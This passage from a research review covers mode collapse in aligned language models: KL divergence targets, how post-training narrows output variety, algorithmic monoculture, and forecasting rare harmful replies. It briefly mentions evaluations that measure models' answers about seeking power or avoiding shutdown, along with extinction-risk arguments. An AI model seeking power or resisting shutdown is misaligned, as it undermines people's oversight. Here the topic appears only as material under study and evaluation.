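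Reverse KL is smallest, at 3 nats, when the robot always fails, because the person never stacks the blocks slowly. Forward KL is infinite regardless, since the robot can't stack them quickly, but the part the robot can affect is also smallest when it always fails. If a failed attempt were harmful, a system that did only things a person sometimes does would still be 20 times as dangerous as a person.

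Christiano suggests rewarding good results instead, but acknowledges that maximizing a score has its own dangers. In a follow-up, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he proposes having the person demonstrate the task in a way the machine can copy. The person and the machine each try to pass for the other, while a second AI system tries to tell them apart. The person always completes the task. In the block example, the person would learn to stack slowly. This works only if both can use the same method. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine won't learn to do either.

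The example also depends on how we describe behavior. If we record only whether the blocks end up stacked, a slow success counts as a success, and both divergences favor an imitator that succeeds 95% of the time. Deciding in advance which differences matter is difficult.

Another reply is that the problem should shrink as imitators become more capable. This is plausible for language models, which can produce any text a person can type, but they may still be unable to work out the right text. The small reasoning models closely resemble the robot in this respect. They repeated themselves because they couldn't identify the correct next step, and repetition was the part of their teacher's behavior they could copy.

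A related debate is whether very advanced imitators could cause human extinction. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) explain why they think six arguments that such imitators could do so are wrong, including a different one by Christiano. Their conclusion could hold even if an imitator did ordinary harm more often than people do.

### Rare behavior at a billion queries a day

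At one million queries a day, a system that copies the staff exactly gives the knife reply about once a day, and at a billion, about 1,000 times a day. The staff would give it just as often at that volume, but few human organizations answer a billion questions a day. A quantilizer at $f = 10\%$ could give it as many as 10,000 times a day at a billion queries.

Testing is unlikely to reveal such behavior beforehand. A test with 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing a one-in-a-million reply, and a 95% chance takes about 3 million queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict the risk from a small test. For each query, the researchers estimate the probability $p$, however small, that the model's answer will show the harmful behavior. They convert $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory suggests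 that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls roughly in a straight line as $\psi$ rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

One test of the forecasting method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When the method used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, its forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all sizes and models in that experiment, it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A similar test used multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with up to 90,000 different sets of instructions for the model. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

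The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, on models that are old by late 2026. The forecasts also depend on users asking the same kinds of questions as those in the test. People trying to cause harm adapt their questions, so the forecasts may be too optimistic about them.

Whether mode seeking helps also depends on how risk is distributed across queries. If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reduces that chance to about one in a trillion, treating the safe reply as a single option. But the same average could come from one query in a million that always produces harm, and lowering the temperature would not help there. As with the rice myth, it would make harm more common on queries where the harmful reply is the most likely one. Jones and colleagues report that risk is often concentrated in the worst queries, although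 small probabilities can also add up to a high total risk when no single query is very dangerous.

### Many copies with the same habit

Always choosing the most common reply creates a different risk, which is that failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 shops each adopt a habit for handling wet phones, and any habit has a 1% chance of being disastrous with the next phone model. If the shops choose their habits independently, about ten of them have a disaster, and the chance that all 1,000 do is $10^{-2000}$. If they all use the same program with the same habit, there is a 99% chance that none has a disaster and a 1% chance that all do. The average is ten disasters either way, but the shared program is far more likely to leave no shop able to help the others' customers.

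Researchers call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites two early results. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave everyone worse off than independent, noisier judgments would. Bommasani and colleagues found in 2022 that systems built from shared components tend to exclude the same people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) adds that institutions using the same classification model make perfectly correlated errors. Sampling varied replies from a language model would weaken that correlation, but copies of the model would still share its blind spots.

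This evidence mostly concerns decisions about people, such as who gets a job, so it bears only indirectly on rare harmful acts. It is also hard to say how much agreement is too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree often because some questions are easier than others. Suppose each model is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so that each is right 60% of the time overall. If their mistakes were independent across all questions, they would be both right or both wrong 52% of the time. If their mistakes are independent only within each group, the figure is 70%.

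*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. It accepts that relying on one algorithm can waste information, but argues that a single system can combine many algorithms and do at least as well as using them separately. The 1,000 shops could share a program that runs several imitators and refers a decision to a person when their outputs differ. But if all the imitators were trained on the same staff, they might make the same mistake, and the program wouldn't refer the decision to anyone.

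## How much variety do aligned language models lose?

A thousand copies of one program fail together only if the program answers in much the same way each time, so it matters how much an assistant's answers vary. In this research, an "aligned" model is one that developers have post-trained to be helpful and acceptable to users. The word doesn't imply that the model is safe or shares anyone's values.

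### Three ways to measure variety

The simplest measures of variety compare wording. Some count the different short word sequences in a set of answers, usually correcting for length, and others calculate the share of words two answers have in common. Such measures would treat "Switch it off and bring it in" and "Power the phone down, then come and see us" as quite different replies, although the advice is the same.

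Measures of meaning address this with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if the directions are identical and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the average distance in meaning is

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j).$$

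A third kind of measure is the effective number of different answers. If someone has sorted the answers into kinds, this number is $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits. The phone shop's staff have 3.1 effective replies. An imitator that samples at a temperature of 0.5 has 2.2, and one that always answers A has 1.

The Vendi score estimates the effective number without any sorting. It is $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities divided by $K$. Identical answers score 1 and completely unrelated ones score $K$. But answers to the same question are never completely unrelated, so the score can be much lower than the number of different ideas. Sixteen answers with sixteen different ideas would score only 3.9 if every pair had a similarity of 0.7, so a Vendi score of 4 doesn't mean that the answers contain only four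 ideas.

### From one forum post to the "hivemind"

In the 2022 forum post "Mysteries of mode collapse", the pseudonymous writer janus reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer every time to questions with many good answers. Janus attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but later added a correction saying that OpenAI had trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, partly on outputs that people had rated highly. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly and found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety, both among repeated answers to one prompt and among answers to different prompts.

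*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known recent measurement. The team collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, selected 100, and sampled 50 answers per request from each of 25 models at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared time to a river.

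These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired answers had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but most such pairs answer different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as describing time as a river and as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Much, but not all, of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question.

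Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found an average similarity of 0.805 within each model. When asked about time, the newer models compared it to a river in 80.5% of their answers, although time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether that share is too high. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a faithful imitator would do so often. The researchers tried to collect human metaphors online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

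### Base models at games and poetry

Neither study compares aligned models with their base models, so neither shows what post-training changed. West and Potts (2025) made that comparison for Llama 3.1 in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They tested the base model, Meta's assistant version and several versions post-trained with Tulu, an open training recipe.

When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models strongly favored 7, as people do. Meta's assistant chose it most of the time. The base model also chose 7 more than any other number, but it spread its choices far more evenly. When asked for ten numbers in a row, some of the larger aligned models used each number about equally often, and more evenly than the base model did. They did this by avoiding repeats. A truly random sequence typically has about three repeats and has none only once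 in 650 tries. For every aligned model, the most common number of repeats was zero.

A predictable player is easy to beat in games such as rock paper scissors. West and Potts had each model play an opponent that could see the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. In their version of hide and seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the opponent searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter models.

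| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | +71 |
| Base model | −15 | +51 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21 | +6 |
| Tulu, all stages | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's assistant | −50 | −38 |

In a small poetry contest, people compared short poems by the base model and two aligned models on four topics. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, the most pleasant poem on none, and the preferred poem on one. Preference rose with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). People who prefer pleasant poems may not regard the aligned models' lower originality as a loss.

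### Tracing the loss through Olmo 3's training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety after each stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all at a temperature of 0.6. The 15 tasks included summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested moral questions.

The versions belong to three lineages trained from the same base model. Think learned to reason at length from about 2.3 million answers written by two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, then trained on about 2.2 million answers from a wider range of sources. Both then went through preference training and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in average distance in meaning at each stage, as a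 percentage of the base model's distance.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Although supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL, it cost Think most of its variety, probably because the two related teachers supplied narrow demonstrations.

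Instruct's 38% is hard to interpret because its fine-tuning began with a model that had already lost 62%. Training on broader data restored some of the lost variety before preference training removed it again. The experiment shows that variety can return during fine-tuning, but not how much Instruct would have lost if it had started from the base model. The lineages also differ in more than the number of teachers, so the breadth of the data is a likely but unproven explanation.

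RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive because most of its versions changed little in other ways. They answered 50 to 61% of grade-school math problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A language model acting as judge rated their stories about equal to the base model's. But one version, after longer training on code, solved 66.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, on the first attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base model. Its answers on that test were at least as varied overall as the base model's.

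### Varied words with the same meaning

The aligned models lost variety in meaning but not in wording. Averaged over all tasks, the distance in meaning fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The wording measure stayed level or rose. Think's stories, for example, varied more in wording than the base model's (0.80 versus 0.23) but less in meaning (0.20 versus 0.54).

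Part of the rise in wording variety may occur because base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures, which lowers the count of distinct word sequences. At a temperature of 1, this base model's wording score for stories was 0.36. Temperature had a much smaller effect on meaning. Lowering it from 1 to 0.6 reduced the base model's average distance by 11%, compared with the 62% that Think lost in fine-tuning.

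Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether Think's answers were alike because the model reasons before it answers. When they made it skip the reasoning, the distance on summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, although they concluded that variety did not recover on any task. The judge also preferred the model's summaries to human reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%, so the added variety may have been mostly bad summaries. On most other tasks, skipping the reasoning made little difference to variety and reduced accuracy.

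### Losing wrong answers or losing right ones

Losing variety can leave customers better off, as when an assistant stops recommending rice for wet phones. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones by measuring the distance between answers on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all answers and among the correct ones only. The table uses their distances for the base model and the finished Instruct model. The last column divides the drop among correct answers by the drop among all answers.

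| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

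On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety was among incorrect answers. On IFEval, the aligned model satisfied instructions in fewer ways than the base model could. The paper's text gives slightly lower shares for most tasks, such as 83% for IFEval and 57 to 64% for mathematics. For MBPP it gives 38%, which looks like the share of the loss due to removing errors, since the paper's table implies about 62% for the rest.

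The split is only approximate, because the distance among correct answers can be measured only on questions with at least two correct answers from the model. The base model answers fewer questions correctly, so its figure comes from a smaller and probably easier set of questions. Easy questions may have fewer distinct solutions, in which case the table understates the narrowing.

Repeated sampling helps less when a model's correct answers are less varied. With one attempt per HumanEval problem, Think solved 87.7% and Instruct 81.2%, but with 16 attempts, Think solved 95.7% and Instruct 98.2%. Think gained less from the extra attempts because they more often repeated the same solution.

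Majority voting, which takes the most frequent of the 16 answers, also helped models with more varied answers more. It raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, and a user would still choose it over the base model with voting.

On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, voting lowered the models' accuracy. Karouzos and colleagues explain that when a model has converged on a misconception, the vote confirms it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the base model's accuracy fell about as much as Think's. The base model went from 10.0% to 8.6%, and Think from 8.6% to 6.9%, while Instruct hardly changed (8.1% to 8.0%). A common misconception can win the vote even when a model still gives many other answers.

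### Many answers in one reply

An assistant can also repeat itself because each reply already contains several answers. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that this explains much of the apparent loss of variety. They distinguish a model that gives different views in different replies (distributional pluralism) from one that presents the range of reasonable views in a single reply (Overton pluralism). In the phone shop, one long reply could tell the customer to switch the phone off, explain how to dry it and add that rice doesn't help. If the program always gave this reply, its replies wouldn't vary, but customers would lose nothing useful.

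One study compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat, its aligned version, on 434 short questions about controversial topics. It also tested the base model with a prompt containing a few examples of good answers. GPT-4 rated the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 5. Overlap is the average share of words that two answers to the same question have in common.

| Model | Helpfulness | Words per answer | Overlap |
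|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.21 | 37 | 0.17 |
| Base model with examples | 4.00 | 203 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.78 | 412 | 0.36 |

The base model usually answered yes or no, while Llama 2 Chat mostly presented both sides. To look for useful content that the aligned model had dropped, Lake and colleagues drew five base model answers for each aligned reply. When a base answer contained something that the aligned reply lacked, the base answer was usually unhelpful. The middle row of the table shows that examples of good answers made the base model's replies more alike without further training.

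Longer answers share more words by chance, but length alone doesn't explain the overlap, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged only 98 words and had an overlap of 0.45. A more serious limitation is that the evidence covers questions where one response can combine several answers. A move in rock paper scissors can't include the other two moves, and one story can't contain the fifteen others that the model might have written. A pollster also can't simulate a divided public well with respondents who all see both sides.

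Stories show most clearly why people disagree about whether narrowing is harmful. A judge model preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so someone who asks for one story is better off with the aligned model. If a million people each ask for one, they get better stories but a much smaller range of them. Jiang and colleagues worry about this collective effect, which ratings of single answers can't detect.

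### When users ask for a different answer

A narrow default does less damage if users can easily get something else. For example, an assistant that knows nothing about the user can reasonably suggest a meat dish, as long as it changes its suggestion for a vegetarian. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) use "default collapse" for the concentration of unprompted answers on one view, and "steerability" for a model's ability to adopt another view when told to. They tested whether training that causes default collapse also damages steerability.

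In one study, researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable options, which represented opposite ends of a cultural dimension such as individualism and collectivism, and the models were trained to choose the same end every time. They soon favored that end on nearly all new questions, even on topics left out of training. With more training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other end. The same happened with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. When the models answered in their own words, they followed these instructions for longer, but this ability also declined.

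Dierking and colleagues deliberately made this training one-sided, and they say it isn't meant to describe deployed assistants, whose training combines many aims. But it shows that measuring only unprompted answers can miss that a model has lost the ability to give other answers when asked. For example, two models may both always give reply A unprompted, while only one can still give C to a customer who asks for the full explanation.

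The researchers also tested whether steering failed because the trained models refused to express the other view or because they could no longer identify it. They described one view and had each model pick the matching option. The model picked wrongly on most of the questions where steering had failed, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

They then trained the Llama models further, only on matching questions like these. Both matching and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their one-sided defaults. So the models could still easily be trained to give the other view, but the matching questions and the steering instructions were worded so similarly that part of the recovery may come from practice at a closely related task.

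## Why do aligned language models collapse onto a few answers?

Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their models collapse by using one-sided training data. Ordinary assistants narrow too, though their developers don't intend it. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations, most of which concern training with rewards, so it helps to work out what that training optimizes.

### The target of reinforcement learning

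Developers usually reward a model for good replies and penalize it for departing from a reference model, the model that training started from. If $p$ is now the reference model's policy and $R_i$ is the reward for reply $i$, training maximizes

$$J(q) = \sum_i q_i R_i - \beta\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Since $R_i = \beta \log e^{R_i/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

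$$J(q) = -\beta \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i\,e^{R_i/\beta}} = -\beta\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,g) + \beta\log Z, \qquad g_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{R_i/\beta}}{Z},$$

with $Z = \sum_j p_j e^{R_j/\beta}$. The model can't change $Z$, so maximizing $J$ means minimizing the reverse KL from the model to $g$. The best possible policy is $g$ itself, the reference probability times $e^{R/\beta}$. Reward-weighted cloning has the same target but approaches it by forward KL.

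Suppose the phone shop's reference model copies the staff perfectly, and a judge gives A a reward of 1.0, B 0, C 1.2 and D −2. The excellent reply scores slightly higher than the adequate one.

| $\beta$ | A, adequate | B, false | C, excellent | D, abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 13.9% | 23.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 31.1% | under 0.001% | 68.9% | under 0.001% |
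| 0.02 | 0.02% | under 0.001% | 99.98% | under 0.001% |

At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the program no longer gives the bad replies but still gives both good ones. At 0.02, it gives nearly every customer the same reply.

### Does reverse KL drop good answers?

Many researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse*, reverse KL reinforces the first high-reward solution found in training, after which the model stops exploring alternatives. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that models trained on automatically checked problems often get better at solving a problem on the first attempt but worse at solving it at least once in many attempts. It calls reverse KL mode-seeking and considers the choice of divergence a neglected remedy. Hu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their survey results.

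This is wrong about where training ends up for a flexible model, because such a model can match its target under either direction. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, that target contains both A and C.

The explanation is more plausible as a claim about how training proceeds, because a model that learns from its own replies may settle on C before it has tried A often enough. Reverse KL can also narrow the output distribution of a model with limited capacity, as it did in Zucchet and Linderman's distillation experiments.

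The penalty in $J$ is also a reverse KL, but it discourages collapse. If every reply received the same reward, the best policy would be the reference model, with all its variety.

### Small differences in reward become large ones

GX-Chen and colleagues, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, locate the problem in the target. Dividing $g_i$ by $g_j$ removes $Z$ and gives

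$$\log\frac{g_i}{g_j} = \log\frac{p_i}{p_j} + \frac{R_i - R_j}{\beta}.$$

The reward difference is divided by $\beta$ and then exponentiated. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one reply about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally common in the reference model. A model that concentrates on one reply in this setting has correctly optimized its training objective. Better optimization, more data or more compute would only bring it closer to the same narrow distribution.

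Two replies with different rewards are equally likely at one value of $\beta$. In the phone shop, that value is $0.2/\log(0.5/0.15)$, or about 0.17. Above it the program favors A, which is more common among the staff, and below it the program favors C, which scores higher. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation with two high-reward modes. The predicted switch was at about 0.132, and the actual switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

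When two replies earn equal rewards, the second term is zero and their ratio stays as it was in the reference model. Equal rewards are common in mathematics, where an automatic check gives every correct answer a reward of 1. If the phone shop's judge gave A and C the same reward, the target would keep them at 10 to 3 for any $\beta$. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one.

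Replacing the penalty with forward KL, $\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, might seem a natural fix. That changes the target to

$$g_i = \frac{\beta\,p_i}{\Lambda - R_i},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the phone shop's original rewards, the two penalties compare as follows.

| Penalty | A, adequate | B, false | C, excellent | D, abusive |
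|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, $\beta = 0.1$ | 31.1% | under 0.001% | 68.9% | under 0.001% |
| Forward KL, $\beta = 0.1$ | 22.7% | 2.5% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Reverse KL, $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.02% | under 0.001% | 99.98% | under 0.001% |
| Forward KL, $\beta = 0.02$ | 4.9% | 0.5% | 94.5% | 0.03% |

At 0.1, the forward penalty brings back some myths and insults and makes the adequate reply rarer. At 0.02, it keeps some of the adequate replies that the reverse penalty loses, but C still dominates. It also leaves the ratio of equally rewarded replies unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues add that training with this penalty doesn't minimize a forward KL to any fixed target, so the usual intuition about mode covering doesn't apply.

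*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same target for the reverse penalty but concludes that the penalty *prevents* mode collapse, because every reply the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but this is a much weaker definition of variety, which the abusive reply meets even though its probability is about $10^{-70}$ at a $\beta$ of 0.02. GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether all high-reward replies have high probability, which is closer to what a user would notice.

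### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

The target amplifies whatever differences in reward it receives. When rewards come from human preferences, the differences partly reflect disagreement among raters. A reward model usually learns from pairs of replies under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

$$P(\text{rater prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)}}.$$

If 60% of raters prefer one reply, its reward is therefore higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Substituting this log ratio into the target makes each reply's probability proportional to its reference probability times $s^{1/\beta}$, where $s$ is its share of the raters' votes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this result for two replies. It reports that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1,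 which raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100. The table assumes a reference model that gives both replies equally often.

| Raters who prefer the first reply | First reply's share, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The same holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains on the preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

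Slocum and colleagues point out that this affects more than political opinions. If people slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the trained model will use that one almost every time. In their geometry example, 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use coordinates. If the reference model uses both equally often, a model trained with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would try coordinates in about 2% of attempts. When only coordinates work, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts uses them is about 24%, whereas a model that kept the 60/40 split would almost certainly use them at least once.

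Some researchers attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, although the penalty also helps preserve variety. It has both effects because minimizing reverse KL, as in distillation, rewards both variety and replies that were common in the reference model. A single number, $\beta$, controls both rewards, so a developer who weakens the tie to the reference model also weakens the reward for variety. Removing the penalty would reduce variety further, since the target would then contain only the majority's choice.

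Amplifying a majority isn't always bad. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If so, a small $\beta$ acts like a majority vote, much as a low temperature did for the chess imitators. But the Bradley–Terry model produces the same reward whether 40% of people hold a different view or every rater makes a mistake 40% of the time.

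### Raters who prefer familiar text

Raters may also share a bias toward text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and relate it to findings in psychology, such as people's tendency to judge easily processed statements as truer and better. They write the reward as

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{true}} + \alpha\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the base model's probability for the reply, used as a measure of how typical it is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which cancels.) The target then becomes

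$$g_i \propto p_i^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{R_i^{\text{true}}/\beta}.$$

Among equally good replies, this is equivalent to sampling the base model at a temperature of $1/(1+\alpha/\beta)$. The bias breaks ties, so it matters most for jokes, stories and other requests with many good answers. It can also override a small difference in quality. With an $\alpha$ of 0.3 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the phone shop's program would give A 94% of the time and C 6%, although C's true reward is higher.

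Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the response with the higher average log probability per token was rated more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and at 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, they got similar estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

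A second test covered four more preference datasets and five base models, with 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 51.6 to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. In one dataset, where GPT-4 had chosen the preferred responses, the range was 57.5 to 60.2%. Human psychology therefore can't be the only source of the pattern, unless GPT-4 acquired the preference from people.

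The evidence shows an association between how typical a response is and how much raters prefer it, but the cause is less certain. Responses matched on correctness can still differ in clarity, tone or length, and a clearly written response may be both more typical and more helpful. Raters who prefer it would then be judging quality rather than familiarity.

The estimates also can't go straight into the formula, because they are for the average log probability per token and the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 would give an exponent of 6.7, but for a response of 100 tokens the estimate corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.0057 and an exponent of about 1.06. The bias could still have a large effect, because the target amplifies it like any other preference. Odds of 1.42 raised to the tenth power favor the more typical response by a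 factor of 33.

### Collapse when replies are equally good

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing the average reward causes collapse by itself, even with perfect exploration. They consider a policy that sets a logit for each outcome and follows the slope of the expected reward. The logits then change at the rate

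$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = q_i\left(R_i - \bar R\right), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q_i}{q_j} = q_i\left(R_i - \bar R\right) - q_j\left(R_j - \bar R\right),$$

where $\bar R$ is the current average reward. The factor $q_i$ makes the rich get richer. A reply that is already common receives a larger update, which makes it more common still.

Suppose the judge gives A and C a reward of 1 and the other two replies 0, and training has no KL penalty. If the shares start at the staff's and follow these equations, A reaches about 96% and C falls to about 3% by the time the two bad replies together fall to 1%. Under the concentrated-target explanation, the program should instead end up near 77% A and 23% C, because the ratio of A to C in the target stays at 10 to 3 with any KL penalty, however small.

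Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they call the collapse inevitable even with equal rewards. If all four replies earned the same reward, $R_i - \bar R$ would be zero for each and nothing would change. In the example, the objective doesn't favor a collapse either, because every split between A and C has the same expected reward. The updates cause the collapse, and without the factor $q_i$ they would leave the ratio of A to C unchanged. A KL penalty also pulls the model back toward the target, as the paper acknowledges, but only weakly when $\beta$ is small.

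In one experiment, a program moved around a grid with four equally rewarding regions. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, concentrated on one region despite an entropy bonus. FlowRL, which is designed to match a distribution of rewards instead of maximizing their average, also concentrated on one region. Something other than the expected-reward objective may therefore have contributed to the collapse.

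*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in a small transformer that learned to find routes through a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, its routes kept getting less varied even after it had solved every training problem. Adding the penalty preserved variety but sometimes reduced accuracy.

They also prove that, with a reward of 1 for a correct route and 0 otherwise, each update has the same loss as supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct routes. This may explain the continued decline. Once every route is correct, the average update is zero, but any batch contains some routes more often than others by chance, and the model copies that imbalance. Suppose a program starts out giving A and C equally often, and in each round it produces 16 replies and then adopts the shares of A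 and C among them. After 50 rounds, the chance that two of its replies differ would fall, on average, from 50% to about 2%. Actual training makes much smaller updates, so the drift would be slower.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues helps compare these accounts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer, and repeated this with several random seeds and values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.03. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one answer. In most runs that answer was 1, which the base model already favored.

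A concentrated target doesn't fully explain this. The two answers earned equal rewards, so the target kept them in the base model's ratio. Both answers should have survived unless the base model almost always wrote 1, and in either case no run should have ended up favoring 2. The results fit better with one answer gaining an early lead that grew during training, whether through the factor $q_i$ or by chance.

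### Demonstrations from too few sources

The last explanation is supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage of training. A model trained on narrow demonstrations becomes narrow by imitating them well. Karouzos and colleagues suspect this happened to Olmo 3's Think model, whose fine-tuning data came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. At that stage, its answers lost the most variety on contested moral questions (78%) and questions about popular misconceptions (79%). Data from two related models is unlikely to cover the range of views that people hold on such questions.

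*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports the idea that the data matter more than the loss function. It found that fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's outputs. Some models start out less varied than the data and others more varied, and fine-tuning can move both toward the variety in the data, as one would expect from forward KL.

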